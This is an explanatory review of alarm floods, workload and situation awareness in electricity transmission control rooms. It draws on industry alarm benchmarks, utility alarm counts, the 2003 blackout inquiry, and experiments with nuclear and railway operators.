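# Alarm Floods, Workload and Situation Awareness in Electricity Transmission Control Rooms

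## What do transmission operators do, and what are workload and situation awareness?

The high-voltage transmission grid carries electricity in bulk from power stations to the local networks that serve homes and businesses. Too much current overheats a line or a transformer. Voltage too far from its normal value can damage equipment, and falling voltage can spread into a collapse. In a transmission company's control room, a few people watch the grid day and night and act when it nears these limits. They are called operators, or dispatchers at some utilities. North American rules use "transmission operator" (TOP) to mean the company, not the person.

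Human-factors research studies how well the tools and tasks of a job fit people's abilities and limits. In grid control rooms, it has examined how many alarms operators receive, how much mental effort the job takes, how well operators understand what the grid is doing and how far they trust their software. For most of the field's history, these questions concerned ordinary screens and calculations. They now also apply to machine-learning models that could recommend actions to operators.

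### The desk, its software and who is in charge

A shift has three to five dispatchers, who typically work 12 hours at a stretch and rotate between days and nights, according to *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, 2021). *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor who share a mid-sized control room with a wall-sized diagram of the grid. Both research teams work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory that has produced much of the research on grid operators.

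In transmission control rooms, automatic generation control adjusts power stations to keep supply in step with demand, but people take most of the other control actions. Much of the work involves talking to other people. An operator gives an instruction by phone, the listener repeats it back, and the operator confirms it. For some equipment, a crew still has to drive to a substation and turn a crank.

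Operators get most of their information about the grid from SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements from the field and sends commands back. Even a small or mid-sized TOP receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. The energy management system (EMS) adds analysis software to SCADA. One of its programs, the state estimator, computes the most likely state of the whole grid from measurements that are noisy, incomplete and sometimes wrong.

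Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) uses that estimate to predict what would happen if equipment failed. The program removes one line, transformer or generator from the model, recalculates the power flows, and lists every limit that the remaining equipment would exceed. It then repeats this for the next element. Engineers call this an *n* − 1 study because one of the grid's *n* elements is missing. The program also simulates credible double losses, such as two lines on the same towers. A single run for the Western Interconnection, the grid of western North America, can cover more than 9,000 simulated losses.

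RTCA marks a loss as "harmful" if it would push equipment past 100% of its rating or voltage outside its limits, and as "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to at least 95% of its normal rating. Sometimes the calculation for a particular loss fails to converge. The cause may be an error in the model or a real prospect of voltage collapse, so the operator will usually phone an operations engineer at once. RTCA calculates where the grid would settle after a loss and assumes it would get there without violent swings. It also does not generally follow the chain of further trips that one loss might set off.

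The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards, requires an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. Most utilities run one every five minutes, which gives staff time to repair the model before the deadline if a program fails to solve.

NERC's standards also divide the authority. The TOP switches lines, transformers and voltage-control equipment, sets operating limits for them and keeps its own area within those limits. A balancing authority matches generation to demand in its area, which holds the grid's frequency near 60 hertz. The reliability coordinator (RC) ranks above both. It watches a whole region, can refuse or delay a planned outage, and can direct TOPs and balancing authorities to act. It has this authority because a problem in one company's area may start in a neighbour's, and only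 the RC sees enough of the region to tell. Anderson and colleagues counted 18 RCs and 180 TOPs in North America in 2024. Some limits protect the region against instability or cascading outages, in which each failure overloads the next piece of equipment. If the grid crosses one of these limits, operators have a fixed time, usually 15 minutes, to bring it back, by cutting off customers if they must.

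### From a tripped line to an action

Anderson and colleagues give a small example from Cascadia, an invented grid that runs on a training simulator. Three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton. Line 3 is out of service, and lines 1 and 2 are each carrying about 70% of their capacity. Suppose line 3 has just tripped. The operator receives some alarms because circuit breakers have opened, and perhaps others because a flow or voltage has crossed a preset value. On the display, line 3 has turned white and the green bars on lines 1 and 2 have thickened.

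No line is over its limit yet. What worries the operator is the next failure. If line 1 went as well, line 2 would have to carry the load of both, and 70% plus 70% is 140% of its limit. It would probably trip in its turn, and a cascade could follow. The operator then opens the RTCA display, which puts the overload for that loss at 34.8%, close to the 40% of the mental sum. (A somewhat lower figure is what one would expect in a meshed network, where part of the displaced power finds other routes.)

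The operator therefore needs a remedy for a problem that has not happened yet. Operators first try actions that cost nothing, such as switching a line or adjusting voltage equipment. Next they change generation, which costs more because it moves the system away from its cheapest operating point. Load shedding, which means cutting off customers on purpose, is the last resort. For overloaded lines into a city, operators can bring power in by another path or run more generation close to the customers, so that less has to travel over the weak lines. The operator tests the chosen step against the present state of the grid and then against other possible equipment losses, because fixing one overload can create another. The operator then phones the RC, which reviews and approves the plan, and whoever controls the generators. If line 3 needs inspecting, the operator also phones a field crew. The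 next RTCA run shows whether the overload has gone from the list.

The same sequence can end with customers losing power. In June 2022 a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, crossed Ohio during record heat and took out 42 lines. The RC had cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages beforehand to strengthen the grid. After the first trips, the TOP and the RC studied the loss of five elements at once and called for 500 megawatts of load shedding to prevent a cascade. Their operators talked continuously by phone. The TOP's staff reported how much load they could drop at each substation, and the RC helped them choose where dropping it would help most.

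### How experienced operators decide

The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters consider one response at a time, rather than comparing a list of options and picking the best, as textbook accounts of decision making describe. In his recognition-primed decision model, an expert sees that a situation resembles earlier ones, which brings a plausible response to mind. The expert imagines carrying it out and acts if it seems to work. If it doesn't, the expert imagines the next one, and continues until one is good enough.

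Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, adapted this model to the grid, and Anderson and colleagues build on their version. The operator takes in cues from displays, alarm logs and phone calls. Some of them fit a known pattern, such as "one more line loss would start a cascade" or "a neighbour's voltage trouble is draining ours". The operator uses the pattern to form a story of what is happening and where it is heading, and checks the story against simple rules, such as whether the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out. The operator also recalls an action script that goes with the pattern, which is a sequence of steps such as rescheduling generation. The operator runs simulations, mentally or with software, before and after choosing the script. At the Seattle desk, the white line and the thick bars were the cues, adding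 70 and 70 was the mental simulation, and RTCA was the check on it.

Experienced operators can usually predict which way an action will move the grid. For example, they know that switching in a capacitor raises the voltage nearby. When the grid is in an unusual state, the size of the effect is much harder to predict, which is why software matters. But Greitzer and Podmore note that operators often have no time to run a study. Instead, they make a small change and watch what happens before making a larger one, or ask a colleague for another view.

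Recognition also works poorly for events that nobody in the room has seen before. For these, Greitzer and Podmore draw on work by Marvin Cohen and colleagues on how people criticise their own first impressions. When there is time and the stakes are high, good decision makers look for gaps in their explanation of events and for cues that contradict it. The danger is that a person can stretch an explanation to fit almost any awkward fact.

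The evidence that grid operators think this way is modest. Greitzer and Podmore applied their model to conversations from one simulated scenario, in which three operators and an RC reconnected parts of a grid after a blackout. They could label the conversations with the model's categories, so it is a workable description, but they did not test it against a rival account of how the same people decide.

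Anderson and colleagues use the model to explain a difference in outlook between operators and the engineers who build their tools. Power system engineers often hold advanced degrees and think in mathematical models. US operators generally come from line and substation crews, or from running reactors and power plants aboard navy ships and submarines. An engineer sees two transformers with the same rating as identical, but an operator may know one of them by its hum, vibration and the stiffness of its crank. Engineers look for the cheapest solution and track how often customers lose supply, whereas operators put protecting the bulk grid above all else and regard customer load as another thing they can switch off. Engineers enjoy new tools, while operators doubt them until they have proved consistent, available and accurate.

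All of this is a generalisation. It relies on a 1999 article by von Meier about occupational cultures, and it describes two trades rather than the individuals in them. Anderson and colleagues also concede that much of what the industry knows about operators and new tools is anecdotal. An optimisation program compares many alternatives and selects the best by some numerical measure, while an operator wants to test whether one candidate works. Anderson and colleagues therefore expect operators not to use a tool if its logic or display does not support that way of working.

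### Situation awareness and workload

Researchers call an operator's mental picture of what is happening situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) defines it as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future. NERC calls it "situational awareness."

*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) illustrates each level of situation awareness with remarks that PNNL researchers collected from operators during simulator training at four utilities. "Frequency is settled at 60.2 Hz" is classed as perception because the operator has read a value correctly. "All of the disconnects are open. That's not normal" is comprehension because the speaker has combined several switch positions and compared them with how the grid should look. The example of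 projection is an operator who did not expect a direct-current tie, a link between separate grids, to trip, because the tie was meant to stay connected through such disturbances. Each level depends on the one before it. An operator who misreads the frequency will misjudge what it means, and one who reads 60.2 Hz without knowing that a high frequency indicates too much generation cannot predict what will follow.

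Fallon also found that operators repeatedly talked about operating limits, plans and what might disrupt those plans, which the three levels left out. This is what one would expect from the recognition model, in which an operator who recognises a situation already has a tentative action in mind. The finding is qualitative and comes from training sessions, and Fallon reports the number of utilities but not the number of operators.

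Workload is the mental demand of the work relative to the operator's capacity. Andersen and colleagues call this demand cognitive load, the mental processing a task requires. Operators monitor the system, answer alarms, run reliability assessments, talk to other control centres and write switching orders (step-by-step instructions for opening and closing equipment), and they do several of these at once. Some of the load is intrinsic to the information. For example, working out where power will flow after a loss of equipment is hard on any display. Extraneous load comes from how the information is presented, such as when an operator has to go through three displays to find the status of one breaker. A better display can reduce extraneous load but not intrinsic load. Andersen and colleagues add that a new tool may itself impose a high load while operators fit it into their work, even if its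 makers say it will reduce load.

The operator's capacity also varies. Lack of sleep and long spells on one task narrow attention and make distraction more likely, so an alarm that is easy to handle at the start of a night shift may be harder eleven hours later.

Workload and situation awareness can vary independently. An operator with more work than one person can manage may still understand the state of the grid fully, while an operator with little to do may have an understanding that is an hour out of date.

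### The 2003 blackout

Something similar happened in Ohio on 14 August 2003. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry of April 2004, puts the last valid alarm at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled, and the operators got no warning on their screens because the EMS had no alarm for that failure. They took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Most of the data behind the displays were still good. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped and reclosed, and a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the news as inaccurate or irrelevant. Automatic pages had alerted the company's computer staff to failing servers, and they restarted one at 15:08 without checking with the control room that the alarms worked. Between 15:05 and 15:42 three 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees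 and tripped. The cascade that followed left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

The Task Force named inadequate situational awareness among the causes of the 2003 blackout, and NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributed the event to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations rather than to the alarm processor. These findings led researchers to study operators' understanding. After the blackout, the power industry began to use recognition-primed decision making in its training, and *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations* (Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues, 2007) used the telephone transcripts to examine why the situation had made sense to the people in it. Greitzer and Podmore think this question is fairer than asking what the operators failed to notice, which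 is easy to answer in hindsight. It also leads to a different remedy. Greitzer and Podmore would help operators see which data matter, whereas someone who believes the operators lacked data would give them more. Greitzer and Podmore's approach seems more promising, because control rooms already take in thousands of measurements every few seconds.

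## How many alarms do operators receive, and when is it a flood?

Alarms should spare operators from watching most of those measurements by interrupting them only when something needs their attention. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA), which write standards for industrial equipment, define an alarm as a notice of an equipment failure or abnormal condition "requiring a timely operator response".

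Few control rooms use the word "alarm" so strictly. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) describes work by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body, and FirstEnergy, the utility whose alarm software stalled before the 2003 blackout. The paper reports that "alarms" in transmission control rooms are scrolling lines of text with very different uses. Some call for action soon, others report system status to help the operator follow events, and the rest concern only equipment specialists.

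Bhatt and colleagues take "timely" to mean anything from at once to within 30 minutes. The 30-minute limit is a convention, and some real problems fall outside it. *Intelligent Prediction of Alarm Response Time in Modular and Data-Centric Transmission Grid* (Bokhari, Krybus and colleagues, 2025) describes software, built with the German grid company 50Hertz, that estimates how long an overheating transformer has before it reaches a critical temperature. If more than an hour remains, the software recommends a response within 40 minutes, which leaves time to reroute power by switching. If less than ten minutes remains, the operator has to react immediately and may have to cut off customers. The 40-minute case would not strictly be an alarm, but an operator would surely want to know about it while there was still time to reroute power.

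### Where the benchmarks come from

EPRI assesses transmission alarm systems against IEC and ISA figures. For one operator's desk, 150 alarms a day is acceptable and 300 is the most manageable. About 5% should have the highest priority, 15% the next and 80% the lowest, so an operator who receives 150 alarms a day would get seven or eight of the highest priority. Ten or more alarms in ten minutes count as a flood.

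These numbers come from refineries and chemical plants. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide to industrial alarm systems, and ISA later covered the same subject in its standard ISA-18.2. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) sets out the EEMUA bands and adds its own labels for two ranges they leave out (2 to 5 alarms in steady running, and 10 to 20 after an upset).

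| Alarms in ten minutes | Steady running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable, unless several need complex responses |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
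| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; the operator will probably abandon the alarm system |

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, and two every ten minutes is 288, so EPRI's daily figures appear to be the first two limits for steady running, rounded up.

Some evidence supports the flood threshold, although the threshold came first. Reising and two other researchers coded videos of plant operators handling upsets in a training simulator, and estimated that responding to an alarm took 49 seconds on average. Earlier work on mental workload suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

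Reising and Montgomery then checked whether real plants kept within the limits. They collected 90 monthly data sets from 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, where a console is the part of a plant that one operator normally runs. About a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter more were in the "manageable" band. The median was 1.77 alarms per ten minutes. No console stayed below ten alarms in every ten-minute period, only two came close, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. The companies admitted that their better consoles were over-represented, because those were the ones with data available. The study also did not link the peak periods to particular upsets, so the two best consoles may have had a quiet month or two.

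### Do the benchmarks suit a grid?

The companies in that study complained that the EEMUA limits lacked context, because the same number applies to a small, highly automated unit and a large, complicated one. Power Magazine's *How to Avoid Alarm Overload with Centralized Alarm Management* similarly complains that EEMUA 191 is vague about particular facilities such as power plants. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system*, a software vendor's blog post, argues instead that the limit depends on the person at the desk, so it makes no difference whether the process produces "gasoline or aspirin or megawatts".

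Octave's argument is good as far as human capacity goes, since grid operators do not read or think faster than refinery operators. But the figure of one minute per alarm comes from refinery work. When a transmission line trips, the operator may have to study the RTCA results, phone the RC and send out a crew, which takes far longer than 49 seconds. A limit of ten alarms in ten minutes may therefore be too high for grid alarms that need a response and too low for messages that need only a glance.

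The threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes transfers less well as a target for designing alarm systems. A refinery upset usually starts in one plant, whereas a storm can damage equipment across a region. The 2022 derecho in Ohio took out 42 lines. On 13 February 2024 the Australian state of Victoria lost two 500-kilovolt lines, ran short of generating reserve and had part of its grid split off as an electrical island. AEMO's *CROWG meeting no 16 minutes* (2024) record that the transmission company AusNet listed alarms among the things its control room had to manage that day, along with communications and deciding which phone calls to take first. Even if every message on such a day were a true alarm, operators could easily receive more than ten in ten minutes. A flood is therefore good evidence that an operator has more alarms than one person can handle, but weaker evidence that the alarm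 system is badly designed.

### How one fault becomes many messages

Much of the load, however, comes from the number of messages each fault produces. Suppose lightning strikes a line that has one circuit breaker at each end. A main relay and a backup relay at each end detect the fault, which produces four messages. Both breakers open, then close automatically about a second later because the lightning has passed and the line is sound, which adds four more. The four relays then reset, bringing the total to twelve. That is enough for a flood, although the fault was over before anyone could read the first message. Ten such strikes in ten minutes would produce 120 messages.

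If the line stays out of service, other messages follow. Its power shifts to neighbouring lines, some of which may exceed their limits. Voltages change at nearby substations, and each one that crosses a preset value raises its own alarm. Engineers usually set up alarms one measuring point at a time, so the system reports every consequence separately and the operator has to work out the common cause. Nuclear plants have the same difficulty. According to EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a reactor trip often sets off hundreds of alarms in the first several minutes.

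Many systems send another message when a condition returns to normal. These messages roughly double the count, and operators seldom need to act on them.

Other messages come from faults in the alarm system itself. A chattering alarm switches on and off rapidly, for example because a contact is loose or a voltage is hovering around its limit. CSIRO's *Research Topic 3 CROF Stage 2 2023* (2023), a report for Australia's national science agency, gives the usual rule that an alarm is chattering if it appears more than six times in a minute. One chattering alarm can add hundreds or thousands of messages a minute until an operator suppresses it by hand and reports it for repair. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, also describes fleeting alarms, which appear and clear very quickly but do not necessarily repeat.

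A stale alarm stays active for a day or more, often because the equipment is out for maintenance or nobody has corrected a wrong setting. It barely affects the rate at which alarms arrive, so it isn't reflected in flood counts, but it clutters the list where operators look for new alarms. Duplicate alarms report the same condition more than once, for example when two instruments on the same equipment both detect low voltage.

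### One desk at FirstEnergy

The most detailed public count from a transmission control room covers one switching desk in FirstEnergy's western area. Bhatt and colleagues report that the desk received 275,565 alarms in 181 days. They report an average of 786 a day, with 170 on the quietest day and 6,467 on the busiest.

The average of 786 does not match the total, because 275,565 divided by 181 is about 1,522. Returns to normal may explain the gap. Bhatt and colleagues report that they make up almost half of all alarms, and 786 is 48% less than 1,522, so the average probably excludes them. This is an inference, as the presentation does not explain the figure.

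The desk far exceeded the benchmarks on either count. An average of 786 is more than two and a half times the manageable maximum, and 1,522 is five times that maximum. At a minute each, 1,522 alarms would take one person 25 hours a day. On the busiest day, a message arrived about every 13 seconds. Even the quietest day exceeded the acceptable level of 150.

The desk was in flood 26.3% of the time, or about three hours of a 12-hour shift on average, so floods were a routine part of the work.

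Two points produced over a fifth of these alarms. One device at one substation produced 34,502, or 12.5% of the total (misstated as 11.4% in the presentation), and a single transformer alarm produced another 24,772, or 9%. Together they sent about 327 messages a day, more than the 300 that EPRI considers manageable for the entire desk. Communication alarms made up 36% of the load, and FirstEnergy classed more than half of those as non-critical. Voltage alarms made up another 18%.

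FirstEnergy also recalculated the daily counts as if it had removed some of the messages. It took out the returns to normal, then the two most frequent alarms and two others, and finally all chattering. Bhatt and colleagues chart the resulting daily counts without giving averages, but the other figures allow a rough estimate for the early steps. If the inference about the average is right, removing the returns to normal leaves 786 messages a day. Removing the top two alarms as well would leave between 460 and 620, depending on how many of their messages were themselves returns to normal. That is still well above 300, and reaching it would depend mostly on removing the two other alarms and the chattering. These were calculations on old data, and operators still received every message.

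The data also cover only one desk at one company. The chart begins on 23 October 2016, so 181 days would end in April and miss the summer thunderstorms, which may make the flood figure too low for a full year. The message log cannot show which messages the operators read. FirstEnergy concluded that it was asking operators "to decide which alarms to ignore". An operator who does this all day will sometimes ignore the wrong one, but Bhatt and colleagues did not measure how often.

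### Counts from 1989 to 2025

Complaints about too many alarms long predate the FirstEnergy data. In 1985, members of an engineering working group on power system control centres disagreed about whether operators were getting too many alarms, so the group surveyed control-centre operators. Some questions needed a yes, a no or a number, and others asked for opinions. Prince, Wollenberg and Bertagnolli (1989), in *Survey on excessive alarms*, concluded that the answers "strongly suggest a need for improvements" in alarm software, and proposed that operators receive one alarm for each event.

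Prince and colleagues also identified a lasting cause of the overload. Designers had ensured that no alarm was lost when many arrived together, but as a result the displays filled faster than anyone could read them. The survey is good evidence that operators felt overloaded, but it collected people's views and did not analyse alarm logs, so it cannot show whether the load has grown since.

The best recent figures on growth come from Transgrid, which runs the high-voltage grid in New South Wales, Australia. Transgrid's *New digital controls for NSW's electricity grid* (2025) reports 306 notifications per operator per shift in 2015, 473 in 2020, 674 in 2023 and 843 in 2025, and projects 1,578 in 2030 if the company does not replace its tools. If a shift lasts 12 hours, 843 notifications average nearly 12 every ten minutes. EPRI's benchmarks would allow between 75 and 150 in the same shift.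 Transgrid's goal for its new system, about 500, would still be more than three times the upper figure.

A notification is not necessarily an alarm in the strict sense, so the comparison probably overstates the problem. Transgrid also published the numbers in a leaflet arguing for spending up to 179 million Australian dollars at electricity customers' expense. A consumer group, the Justice and Equity Centre, objected that the company had not shown at what point complexity becomes too much for existing tools and more staff to handle. Transgrid replied in *System Security Roadmap Operational Technology Upgrades* (2025) that the industry has no established method for setting such a threshold, although it had chosen 500 notifications a shift as the right level.

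The upward trend is still plausible. EPRI's *Evolving Transgrid's Operational Technology (OT) Capability* (2025) found that between 2015 and 2024 the number of generating companies dealing with the control room more than quadrupled and the number of generator connections almost doubled. Many small wind, solar and battery sites are replacing a few large coal plants, and each new connection adds protection devices with their own alarms. Bokhari and colleagues expect alarms to become more frequent in Germany too, because renewable power needs more substations and transformers and existing equipment is ageing.

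Some published totals are far larger, but they measure something different. *Machine Learning Pipelines for Intelligent Alarm Management in Power Systems* (Mitrentsis, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that some European grid companies record hundreds of thousands of SCADA events a day, many of which need no action. CSIRO found 22 million alarms, or about 500 a minute, in one month of data from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which oversees the grid across several states. Chattering alarms made up 77% of the total, and the worst spikes reached 3,500 alarms a minute.

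No operator reads 500 messages a minute, because the EMS hides low-priority messages before they reach the desk (Kelly, 2024, *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3 Control Room of the Future*). Kelly examined another two months of AEMO data, from April to June 2023. The data set held 8.8 million records, most of them about computer systems, communications and other matters unrelated to running the grid. Its monthly count was a fifth of CSIRO's. A change in chattering alone could account for most of the difference, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between companies based on raw counts.

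Kelly's team also found that a spike in alarms is a poor guide to whether something serious has happened. They first looked for incidents by searching the AEMO data for spikes, but some major incidents had not caused large ones. On 8 June 2023 the grid suffered a non-credible contingency, the term in Australian rules for a loss of equipment so unlikely that operators do not normally prepare for it. The number of alarms barely rose, and the team found the event only because operators had logged it.

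## What reduces alarm load, and does it help operators?

Between 2014 and 2016, EPRI held two workshops on alarms in transmission control rooms, ran two surveys and visited three sites. In connection with a workshop in August 2015, it asked participants to rate the importance of six issues from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Bhatt and colleagues list these as nuisance alarms and floods, methods of grouping and filtering alarms, finding root causes, alarm philosophy, alarm displays, and training in the alarm functions already included in an EMS. The interest in training suggests that some companies owned alarm software that their operators did not use.

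### EPRI's method

EPRI mostly recommends routine upkeep of the alarm system, starting with an alarm philosophy, a rulebook that covers what warrants an alarm, how staff set priorities, who is responsible for changes and how the company will measure results. Without such rules, engineers tend to turn every available signal into an alarm. *Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) describes this habit at OG&E, an Oklahoma utility whose operators had to acknowledge thousands of alarms a day.

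The company then separates the three kinds of message that share the alarm list. True alarms appear in one EMS window and status information in another. Messages for equipment specialists go straight to them, bypassing the control desk. Bhatt and colleagues note that a company can do this without replacing or upgrading its EMS.

Staff then give each true alarm a priority. EPRI's target is to have 5% at the highest level. If half the messages had that label, it would not help operators decide where to look first.

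The company also analyses at least eight weeks of logs to find floods, chattering alarms and the most frequent alarms, and fixes the worst problems. This can reduce the load quickly where a few points produce much of it, as at FirstEnergy. The company has to keep measuring afterwards, because new equipment brings new alarms. EPRI's last recommendation is to develop better overview graphics.

EPRI's *Improving Distribution Control Center Situational Awareness with New Alarm Management Philosophies* (2020), a later version for local distribution companies, adds audits of changes to alarm settings and puts automatic processing of live alarms sixth out of seven steps, after the clean-up. Transgrid is following a similar order in New South Wales. EPRI describes Transgrid's alarm project as a way to reduce volumes and prepare the data for "future intelligent alarm processing solutions". This order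 makes sense because software that groups or ranks alarms will work badly if half its input comes from loose contacts and wrong settings.

The slowest step is rationalisation, in which people who know the equipment review every possible alarm and decide whether to keep it. OG&E did this for its reclosers, which are circuit breakers on local power lines that open during a fault and then try to close again. One type of recloser had 57 data points that could raise an alarm and the other had 45. Recloser experts and senior operators kept nine points in all. The most urgent alarms require an immediate response. The least urgent require a response within a day, a much looser limit than EPRI's 30 minutes.

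Hemmati and colleagues applied the new rules to logs from January to May 2023. The rules would have cut monthly alarms from the first type of recloser by 60% to 99.4%, and from the second by at least 97%. In May the first type produced 184,782 alarms, 62 times as many as in April. The number that needed operator action was almost the same in both months (1,057 and 1,061), so almost all of the additional alarms needed none.

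These figures were recalculated from a distribution control room's old logs, before OG&E had built the new displays. The reduction also depends partly on what counts as an alarm, because the other messages would move to a second window. For operators who still needed to read those messages, effort would fall by less than these percentages.

### What alarm processing can hide

Even after a clean-up, a large storm can cause a flood of true alarms, so software can also process alarms as they arrive. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) distinguishes three ways to treat alarms that the software classes as unimportant. Filtering removes them completely. Suppression keeps them off the main display but lets the operator call them up. Prioritisation shows all alarms and marks the most important.

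Filtering demands the least attention from operators but carries the greatest risk, because designers cannot foresee every disturbance and a discarded alarm may matter. Suppression keeps the alarm available, but the operator has to think to look for it and spend time doing so. Prioritisation hides nothing, but an operator may overlook an urgent alarm among many minor ones.

The rules for choosing which alarms to hide can be simple. If a transformer passes its second temperature limit, the software can drop the alarm for the first. It can also wait a few seconds before displaying an alarm, which removes those that flicker. OG&E plans such a delay for its voltage regulators, which logged over a million alarms in January 2023, most of them too brief to appear on the operators' screens. But EPRI's *Control Room of the Future*, the 2024 report on Kelly's work with AEMO, found that some important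 alarms switched on and off during major incidents, so a filter for flickering alarms might have removed them.

A more ambitious method groups alarms by cause. In a nuclear plant, the software might report that a pump has tripped and suppress the low-flow alarm that follows. Suppressing consequences works less well on a grid, because the operator often has to deal with them. When line 3 trips between Seattle and Renton, the danger is an overload on lines 1 and 2. Grid software should therefore group the consequences with their cause but keep them visible.

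Prince and colleagues propose one alarm per event, which would reduce the twelve messages from a lightning strike to a single message, such as "line tripped and reclosed". This summary may hide an unusual detail. For example, if the backup relay operated but the main relay did not, the line would be back in service but its main protection might be broken. To catch such cases, the software can raise a new alarm when an expected message fails to arrive, a technique on the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of processing methods.

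Sometimes the cause of an alarm flood does not raise an alarm itself. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tested ways of finding the root cause of simulated alarm storms in telephone and data networks. In 12 of 200 incidents, a site had lost power and could not raise an alarm, although equipment that depended on it did. Simple rules and language models that used only the alarm list never identified the site. Two methods also used a map of the network's connections; one found the site in all 12 cases and the other in 10. The data were synthetic, but a substation whose communication equipment loses power would pose the same problem.

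Machine learning offers another way to group alarms, by comparing them with past incidents. EPRI trained a model on 3,271 AEMO alarm records to recognise those that belonged to an incident. It classified about 93% of 82 test records correctly, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 80%, because 66 of the 82 did not belong to an incident.

### Experiments with nuclear operators

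Fewer alarms should give operators more time to think, but may not lead to better decisions. Since the early 1980s, nuclear researchers have tested whether reducing alarms helps operators, with conflicting results. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed this research.

In a 1985 experiment, seven two-person crews worked through 12 simulated scenarios. Crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario and 51% of those that came late. A filter that removed about half the alarms made little difference, although the researchers changed the display at the same time and could not fully separate the two effects. A Japanese system that ranked alarms by colour did better in tests with nine three-person crews, published in 1988 and 1989. It did not help crews identify the first fault, but they detected a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. In a 1992 EPRI test with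 15 licensed operators, suppressing the alarms that normally follow a reactor or turbine trip halved the number of unusual alarms they missed. One operator objected that the timing of the routine alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

The Commission then sponsored an experiment to separate these influences. Researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory and Norway's Halden Reactor Project recruited six two-person crews of professional operators from the plant the simulator was modelled on. Each crew tried eight alarm designs, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one, for 96 trials.

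The designs varied in their display, amount of processing and treatment of less important alarms. Some displays used tiles, fixed panels that each light up for one alarm. Others combined tiles with a list of messages, or placed the alarms in diagrams of the plant. Processing removed no alarms, nuisance alarms (about half the total), or both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three quarters). The designs either suppressed the less important alarms or listed them on a separate screen. The researchers measured the state of the plant and the crews' task performance, situation awareness and workload, and asked the operators for their opinions.

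Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The alarm designs had few significant effects on performance, situation awareness or workload, and these tended to depend on the scenario's complexity. Even removing three quarters of the alarms made little measurable difference. Operators still clearly preferred the greatest reduction, and identified no important information that it had removed.

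The researchers concluded that the effects really were modest, because all the designs were good, the operators had plenty of other information, and they changed how they gathered it to suit each design. That is plausible, but an experiment with six crews can reliably detect only large differences, and when every crew succeeds there is little room for improvement. The researchers also deliberately avoided poor designs, so even the version without processing was probably much better than a desk where one faulty device sends a message every few minutes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against cleaning up a bad alarm system, but better evidence that operators can like an alarm system without performing measurably better with it.

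The operators found message lists slow to read, disliked scrolling through them and abandoned them when many alarms arrived. They did value the lists later in a disturbance, when they wanted to know the order of events. Their comments are useful for transmission because alarms there usually come as message lists.

They also preferred to call up suppressed alarms rather than have a low-priority list always on view. They worried that a second list might distract them or that they might read the wrong list. EPRI's separate status window could cause the same problems, so companies should test it with operators during a simulated disturbance before relying on it.

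### Alarm handling in a railway control room

Operators who supply electricity to trains do work closer to that of transmission operators. They use SCADA, open and close circuit breakers remotely, and coordinate with maintenance crews by phone. For *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) observed six of these operators, half the staff of a London control room, during two day and two night sessions of four and a half hours each.

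In those 18 hours the operators received 22 alarms, or one every 49 minutes. They expected half of these because of maintenance or testing. An unexpected alarm took 78 seconds to handle on average, and an expected one about 23 seconds. (The published average for expected alarms is 42 seconds, but that figure comes from dividing the total by six instead of eleven.) At 78 seconds per alarm, the refinery calculation would give a limit of about six alarms in ten minutes rather than ten. Eleven unexpected alarms are too few to set a new threshold, but they support the view that the refinery limit is too high for electrical faults.

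After each alarm, the operators also said whether they had received too much information or too little. Alarms with too much information took about twice as long to handle overall as those with too little. Dadashi and colleagues suggest that operators are better at finding missing information than at sorting through an excess. Complicated faults could also explain the difference, since they may both produce more information and take longer to resolve.

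The most worrying finding was that when operators expected an alarm from maintenance work, they usually accepted it without consulting other sources. This had little to do with the number of alarms. Operators recalled mistakenly attributing unexpected alarms from the same area to the work. They noticed in time, but said this could have caused major problems.

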